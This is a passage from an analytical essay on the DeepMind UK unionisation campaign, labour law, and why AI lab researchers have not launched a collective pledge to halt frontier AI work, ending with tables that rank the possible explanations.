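The CWU said the wider campaign would include "research strikes", in which employees would refuse to work on core products such as Gemini. Such a strike resembles a pledge to refuse a named project, except that Gemini is Google's main AI product and many people at DeepMind work on little else.

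On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026), but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. The offer started a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, and delayed any application to the CAC (Reuters). The CWU welcomed the talks, and its national officer for technology, John Chadfield, had written that he hoped to avoid the statutory procedure (Computer Weekly).

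The talks failed. Chadfield complained that managers had left the talks to the human resources department, which treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides. Its point about opponents is fair, since nobody has yet asked everyone in the office what they want.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who supported the union, left DeepMind in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that she had resigned over military contracts. Liguori also published a clause in DeepMind's employment contract that barred researchers from ever disparaging the company. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the company now plans to change the clause, including for people who have already signed it. If it does, her resignation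 will have helped her former colleagues, though she can no longer vote with them.

On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the CAC to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The DeepMind organisers emailed all UK staff the same day, urging them to vote when the ballot was held. The CAC had published a decision on the two unions' application at Google UK a year earlier (Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome*, 2025).

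The ballot had not taken place when Steinhorn wrote about it on 1 December. Her sources hoped that more than half of about 1,200 employees would vote. WIRED had reported that roughly 1,000 would qualify, all in product-focused roles, so the boundaries of the bargaining unit may not be settled, and a disagreement about them could cause further delay. The same branch of the CWU represents staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and their case went to a CAC hearing after the two sides couldn't agree on whether to include managers (Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration*, 2026).

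DeepMind staff may have another union to choose from. In November Google agreed to let Prospect, which is not part of the application, recruit at its UK offices under a new right of access (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

### Can a union bargain about weapons?

According to Steinhorn's sources, DeepMind argues that a union could negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts or technologies employees work on. DeepMind is largely right about what the law can force it to do. Bargaining imposed by the CAC covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add something else. In their petition at Google UK, the unions ask for recognition on only those three subjects.

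Winning the ballot would therefore give employees regular meetings with management, where they could raise the Pentagon deal, but no say over it. If management refused to discuss the deal, the union could hold a strike ballot.

However, the law limits what they could strike about. In 1977, BBC staff threatened to stop the broadcast of a football final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked them because this was a political protest and not a dispute about their employment. One of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested that the ruling might have been different if the staff had first asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts.

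The demand for a right to refuse projects closely resembles Denning's suggestion. DeepMind staff could probably strike for this right lawfully, but a strike to make Google cancel its military contracts would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. A right to refuse could still hurt those contracts if enough staff used it.

### The debate over a union for AI safety

The LessWrong author who proposed resigning at a red line doubted that a union would work in the United States. Employers there must bargain over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", and the author thought it a stretch for that phrase to cover the safety of a company's models.

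The author worried most about what happens to strikers. In its 1938 Mackay Radio decision, the Supreme Court said that employers could permanently replace people who strike for better terms. Those strikers go on a priority list for future vacancies, but the author doubted that a lab would take them back, and a place on the list is little help to someone on an H-1B visa. Employers must reinstate workers who strike over violations of labour law, but a lab can cross a safety red line without breaking labour law.

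Some commenters were more optimistic. One pointed out that the law excludes supervisors based on powers such as hiring, firing, disciplining or directing others with independent judgment, so a researcher who leads a project without such power over colleagues could still join a union. The commenter also noted that union contracts can let shares keep vesting during a strike.

If equity kept vesting during a strike, striking would cost a researcher with a lot of unvested equity much less, but the union would first have to get the lab to agree to this in a contract. The author became more hopeful about a union after reading the labour lawyer Matt Bruenig's reply.

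The right to replace strikers is less useful to an employer that can't find replacements. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind hasn't laid anyone off in years and worries about losing staff, and that training a new recruit might take longer than a model stays current. This supports Alex Turner's view that a few people have great leverage. But other employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened their position. Labs are also using AI for more of their research.

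Steinhorn's sources and a commenter on the LessWrong post wanted researchers to organise before automation made them replaceable. The commenter feared that AI might begin to improve itself within nine months. Forming a union may take longer than that, since 21 months passed between the start of the DeepMind campaign and the application to the CAC.

In the dispute over whether unions are a form of price-fixing, one commenter argued that a union is no different from people who share a lake agreeing to limit their catch. A critic of unions answered that overfishing harms others, and that governments can prevent it by taxing fish. By that reasoning, researchers who refuse to build a dangerous model have a better case than workers who want higher pay, because the researchers are trying to prevent harm to people outside the company. The critic would still prefer a tax or a law to a strike.

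### What a union adds to a pledge

A union has paid organisers and often a strike fund, whereas whoever runs the proposed pledges for AI labs would have to hire organisers and raise a fund. A union also negotiates with the same employer year after year, while a pledge may end once its signers have acted. A union member who works through a strike will therefore need the strikers' support in the next dispute, and an employer that breaks an agreement will have to negotiate the next one with the same union.

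The law also protects union members better, although American law protects some groups without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of seven non-union men who had walked out of a freezing machine shop. But they were protesting about their own working conditions, and employees who walked out because a model might endanger the public couldn't count on the same result. A research strike would be risky in the United States even with a union, because the law doesn't protect people who refuse some of their tasks while continuing with others.

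Managers are easier to include in a pledge than in a union. A research director who can't join a union could still promise not to recruit replacements or reassign strikers' work. That would make a strike by the rest of the lab more effective, although the director would have no legal protection.

A pledge can also cover several companies from the start. American and British law restrict strikes in support of workers at other companies. Unions can sometimes avoid these restrictions by holding separate disputes at the same time, as the UAW did when its contracts with three carmakers expired on the same day. AI labs have no union contracts to coordinate in this way. Only 3.7% of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, according to figures Steinhorn quotes.

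One of the DeepMind employees she interviewed thought fear of human extinction might eventually start a union movement in the United States. The same employee said people at Anthropic were unusually loyal to their chief executive, but that some had become interested in organising. The DeepMind organisers hope staff of OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy their campaign.

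## Why no such pledge has been widely adopted

No conditional pledge for frontier lab staff was openly collecting signatures in early December 2026. The fullest plan, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, still had no organiser or signers. A handful of colleagues may have privately promised to resign together and would have had no reason to announce it, but a pledge that needed hundreds of people could hardly recruit them in secret.

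Some campaigns that year had parts of a conditional pledge. Several senior Google employees told Alex Turner they would take a stand over the Pentagon deal if Jeff Dean did, and DeepMind's union supporters threatened research strikes. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, whose partners included National Nurses United and the Women's March, invited anyone to walk out on 20 October, whether or not they worked in AI. It had a fixed date instead of a minimum number of participants.

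### Nobody has tried to run one

The May 2026 proposal lists reaching enough lab employees as an unsolved problem. Employees risk their jobs if they organise a pledge, and outsiders who could organise one safely have fewer contacts in the labs.

Turner's experience suggests that established organisations may not organise collective action. In February 2026 Turner asked the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a non-profit founded to give the field a unified voice, to support Anthropic against the Pentagon. By Turner's account, its leaders told a conference audience that they would poll members on a statement, then never held the poll. Members would have risked far less by voting than by walking out.

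However, people can organise quickly when enough of them want the same thing. OpenAI's staff gathered more than 700 signatures within days in 2023, without a special platform or an escrow agent. A campaign may not need a prominent leader either. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's union supporters drew some inspiration from a Serbian student movement that deliberately had no figurehead. The lack of an organiser is certainly the immediate reason no pledge exists, but potential organisers may have held back because they expected too few people to sign.

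### Many employees do not want to stop

An OpenAI employee wrote in a forum discussion that they felt good about accelerating AI capabilities there. They took the danger from superintelligence seriously but thought there was only a tiny chance of it killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades. They opposed a pause because they thought it would deprive people of AI's benefits, break promises, and let computing power build up for a sudden jump when the pause ended. They would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance, so a red-line pledge might interest them, but a pledge to stop work now would not.

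*Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?* (Eth 2023) describes several reasons why researchers who worry about extinction keep working on AI. Some believe that their own work isn't dangerous. Others believe that the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) outweigh the risks, or that it would be worth building even if it caused human extinction. An assurance contract can't overcome these reasons, because none of them depends on what colleagues do.

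Surveys have not shown how common such views are inside the labs. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 73% of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about both AI-enabled bioweapons and AI-assisted authoritarian control. But the survey covered the wider field, and people can be very concerned about a danger without wanting to stop work. Nobody appears to have published the survey of lab staff that the May 2026 author wanted.

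About a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier", as did their chief executive. No clearer figure is available. David Krueger, founder of the non-profit Evitable, told Fortune (2026) that many signers were probably acting on "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes.

Opinion may have hardened since then. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) reported that some researchers wanted all training of new models to stop, while others were confident that people would always be able to control AI. These interviews show that both groups exist but not how large either is.

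If most employees don't want a slowdown, even a pledge with perfect secrecy and a generous support fund would attract few signers.

### Shares and visas

Employees who resign may forfeit unvested shares, and a successful pledge could reduce the value of everyone's vested shares. In a forum discussion about how labs could prepare for a pause, one commenter advised labs to pay staff mainly in money, because shares in future profits would lose much of their value if the company stopped improving its models.

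Employees' equity is large enough to affect whether they want a pledge to succeed. At the offer price in November 2026, Anthropic employees held an average of $43.9 million in equity. If a three-month stoppage lowered the share price by 10%, an employee with that much would lose about $4.4 million on paper, compared with $250,000 in pay. They would lose the $4.4 million whether or not they signed. Someone who valued the slowdown at $3 million would therefore be $1.4 million worse off if the pledge succeeded, even before giving up any pay, and would have a reason to hope it failed.

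Staff might even organise against a slowdown. The post that started the discussion warned that a sudden pause could provoke a backlash like the one that followed Sam Altman's dismissal. The letter that nearly all OpenAI employees signed in 2023 helped protect the sale of their shares. It is some of the best evidence that equity matters to staff, though the signers had other reasons too.

Money also seems to have kept an earlier group from leaving. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* cites a New York Times account of the DeepMind founders' attempt to break away from Google in 2017. Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. They may have had other reasons for staying, and some people do give up money to leave, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned.

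Needing a visa is a serious obstacle for some employees, but it doesn't explain why nobody has started a pledge among citizens and permanent residents.

### Staying to do good

Many worried employees believe they are more useful inside a lab. Scott Alexander's case against SURA, as Mowshowitz summarises it, compares two plans. Plan A is a global pause. Under Plan C, which applies if there is no pause, the more careful companies build powerful AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail. The careful companies will then need employees who care about safety, and Plan C is less likely to work if those people have already quit.

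Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may well fail and that people should prepare for this, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that a moderate campaign for people to quit would harm Plan C, and suspects it might help. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly trying to dominate the world with AI, because supporters of both approaches think they are the good guys and must therefore build powerful AI before anyone else does.

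Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon's warning and stayed at Anthropic, which makes sense if he expects to do more good there. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies from people like Hubinger more shocking than Coxon's resignation.

Alexander's argument is much stronger against quitting alone than against a conditional pledge. SURA asks people to stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, while a pledge across several labs would protect a careful lab's lead over the other participating labs. The Anthropic employee who stayed because too few people at other labs seemed to agree should find such a pledge attractive. The wish to do good from inside is therefore a better explanation for why so few people resign than for why nobody has launched a pledge across labs.

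### Names, red lines and legal risk

According to the May 2026 proposal, there is no risk-free way to check a work email address. Almost a quarter of the people on the launch-day list for "Pacing the Frontier" hid their names, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. More would presumably want to hide their names if they were threatening to stop work. Distrust would mean fewer people signed a pledge, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent one. About 250 of Turner's colleagues signed a petition he organised, and more than two dozen people trusted Mills with what they knew.

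Disagreement over red lines is a weaker explanation, because signers need to agree on a red line only if their pledge has one. Two of the three proposals for AI labs relied entirely on the number of signatures, and nobody launched those either. Still, safety questions rarely unite people as easily as "We Will Not Be Divided" did. One forum writer noted that the letter had a simple moral issue, a clear opponent and support across companies, and doubted that anyone would organise a similar petition about how to test models for deception.

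Legal risk is harder to assess, because no court has ruled on a pledge like this. *The Open Letter*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, criticized the signers of "Right to Warn" for worrying about their confidentiality agreements instead of the dangers of AI. Their worry at least suggests that such agreements can discourage people from speaking.

Dismissal is a more familiar danger. Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, according to Lovely. Curi reports that OpenAI fired three employees on 1 October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. The allegation doesn't involve a pledge, but the firings may have made colleagues more cautious about joining one. However, lab researchers criticise company strategy on X,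 often without losing their jobs.

The most advanced campaign is in London, where employees who strike lawfully have more protection than in the United States. This is consistent with legal risk being the main obstacle to organising, but the campaign began over military contracts, so its location may have more to do with DeepMind than with British law.

### Letters are easier and sometimes work

Zeteo reported that when Coxon resigned, many people who still worked at major AI companies publicly agreed with the warning. Some had "safety" in their job descriptions. Replying to a post takes a minute, and people who do so may feel they have already taken a stand. Signing an open letter is almost as easy, especially when managers approve.

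Less demanding methods have also brought some results. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill that would require independent audits. Employees told Curi that they had helped push the company towards regulation. OpenAI said it based its policy positions on what it saw in its own technology, and people close to the companies said executives were also responding to public anger about AI. Even if staff deserve only part of the credit, employees who mainly want better laws have good reason to keep writing letters.

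People who want training to stop have got much less from these methods. Wright notes that OpenAI and Anthropic don't need the government's permission to slow down, yet have continued to train more powerful systems. If no pledge exists because employees have easier ways to object, interest in one should grow as those ways fail. Something like this happened at Google, where DeepMind staff turned to a union after letters failed to prevent the Pentagon deal.

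### Why company leaders want governments to act

In July 2026 the heads of the labs were saying that AI might need to slow down, but that no company could do it alone. Altman told reporters in Washington that he had talked to White House officials about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", according to Axios. He later said on a podcast that society might need time to adapt to some new capabilities. In June, Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.

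Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever its rivals do, although all of them might be safer if everyone slowed down. On this view, the natural next step is for governments to act, because unlike employees they can make rules for every company in their country, inspect data centres and negotiate with China. A threat from employees may also achieve little if their chief executive already wants a slowdown but is afraid to start one.

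However, governments may need pressure to act. President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "HOAX" that would make it harder for the United States to compete with China, according to Wright. A work stoppage would be harder for politicians to ignore than a letter. For example, 500 researchers at the leading labs could promise to stop work for a month unless Congress had voted on a pacing bill by 30 June. Axios reports that investors' hopes for AI support roughly 40% of the stock market, so a credible threat would get attention in Washington.

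That attention might not help the researchers. A stoppage would mostly hurt the labs, which could lobby for the bill, but only Congress could pass it. Politicians might also blame the signers for any fall in share prices. A source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had already "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. A pledge might put more useful pressure on companies that were already negotiating an agreement, because they would need their best scientists to accept it.

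Employees could also hold their leaders to promises that don't depend on a government. Soon after Anthropic's stock market listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe and would remain under human control. His promise would need more work before it could serve as a red line, since outsiders can't observe how confident Anthropic is.

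### Are researchers losing their leverage?

A pledge to stop work is useful only if a lab needs the people who sign it. Lovely argued in May 2026 that AI workers' power was near its peak, because the people who trained models were still almost irreplaceable but were trying to automate their own jobs.

The labs' own figures support this. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Working without help, its agents completed an estimated 46% of those they were given in October, up from 23% in March.

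These numbers don't measure the share of researchers a lab could do without. People still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic's estimate relied on ratings from its own models. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of their tasks, so people who can notice and repair the failures are still essential. If a project consisted of ten such tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would complete it unaided about once in 2,400 attempts.

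The effect of a stoppage would depend partly on which tasks AI agents could take over. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. A lab might therefore keep an existing training run going during a month-long stoppage by its researchers, but struggle to do much else.

Automation could also give a few people more leverage. If 50 researchers directed agents that did the work of 1,000, those 50 could halt the lab and would find it easier to organise. But the lab could also buy them off for less. Retention bonuses of $15 million each would cost $750 million for 50 people, compared with $15 billion for 1,000.

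Ordinary tech workers have already lost bargaining power. Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), an interview with JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, attributes much of the recent loss to AI. In *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (Blanc 2026), Tan also said that higher interest rates made employers less generous from 2022, and that companies used layoffs to get rid of AI ethics teams and others whose politics they disliked. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan 2026) found that Google employees' leverage also appeared limited after the Pentagon deal.

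Elite AI researchers, by contrast, are extremely scarce and have enormous influence over their employers, according to Curi. An OpenAI investor said that AI companies must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people. But Lovely doesn't expect AI workers to turn companies away from their main goal of replacing human workers, though they can, in Lovely's view, affect whether their employer signs a military contract.

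Researchers are losing leverage as they become easier to replace, so a pledge that takes two years to reach its threshold may take effect when the lab no longer needs most of its signers. This loss of leverage doesn't explain why nobody launched a pledge in earlier years, when researchers were harder to replace.

### Which explanations have the best evidence

The table ranks the explanations by strength of evidence, not importance, and lists ways an organiser could test them.

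| Explanation | Evidence | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Nobody has organised a pledge** | Very strong, but the lack of an organiser itself needs explaining | Launch one |
| **2. Many staff don't want a slowdown** | Fairly strong, from employees' statements and low support for mild letters | Survey lab staff anonymously |
| **3. Shares make it too costly** | Strong on the sums, moderate on how they affect decisions | See whether people who have sold their shares are more willing to sign |
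| **4. Letters are easier** | Moderate | See whether interest in a pledge grows after letters fail |
| **5. Staff do more good inside** | Moderate for quitting, weak for a pledge across labs | Offer pledges with and without rival labs |
| **6. Staff don't trust anyone with their names** | Moderate to weak | Compare interest in secret and public pledges |
| **7. Visas make it too risky** | Strong for visa holders, weak for everyone else | Offer visa holders a milder action |
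| **8. Legal risk deters people** | Weak | Offer the same pledge in Britain and the United States |
| **9. Signers can't agree on a red line** | Weak, since a pledge doesn't need one | Offer a pledge with only a threshold |

Several obstacles can also combine to keep a pledge small. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and 300 of them want a slowdown. Half of them would rather work for one from inside the lab, which leaves 150. Only 40% of the 150 are in a position to stop work, and only half of those 60 trust the organisers with their names, so the pledge gets 30 signers.

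| Obstacle removed | Signers |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Distrust of the organisers | 60 |
| Preference for working from inside | 60 |
| Cost of stopping work | 75 |
| All three | 300 |

The organisers could reach a threshold of 50 by removing any one of the three obstacles. To reach 200, they would have to remove all three, since removing any two would bring in at most 150 people.
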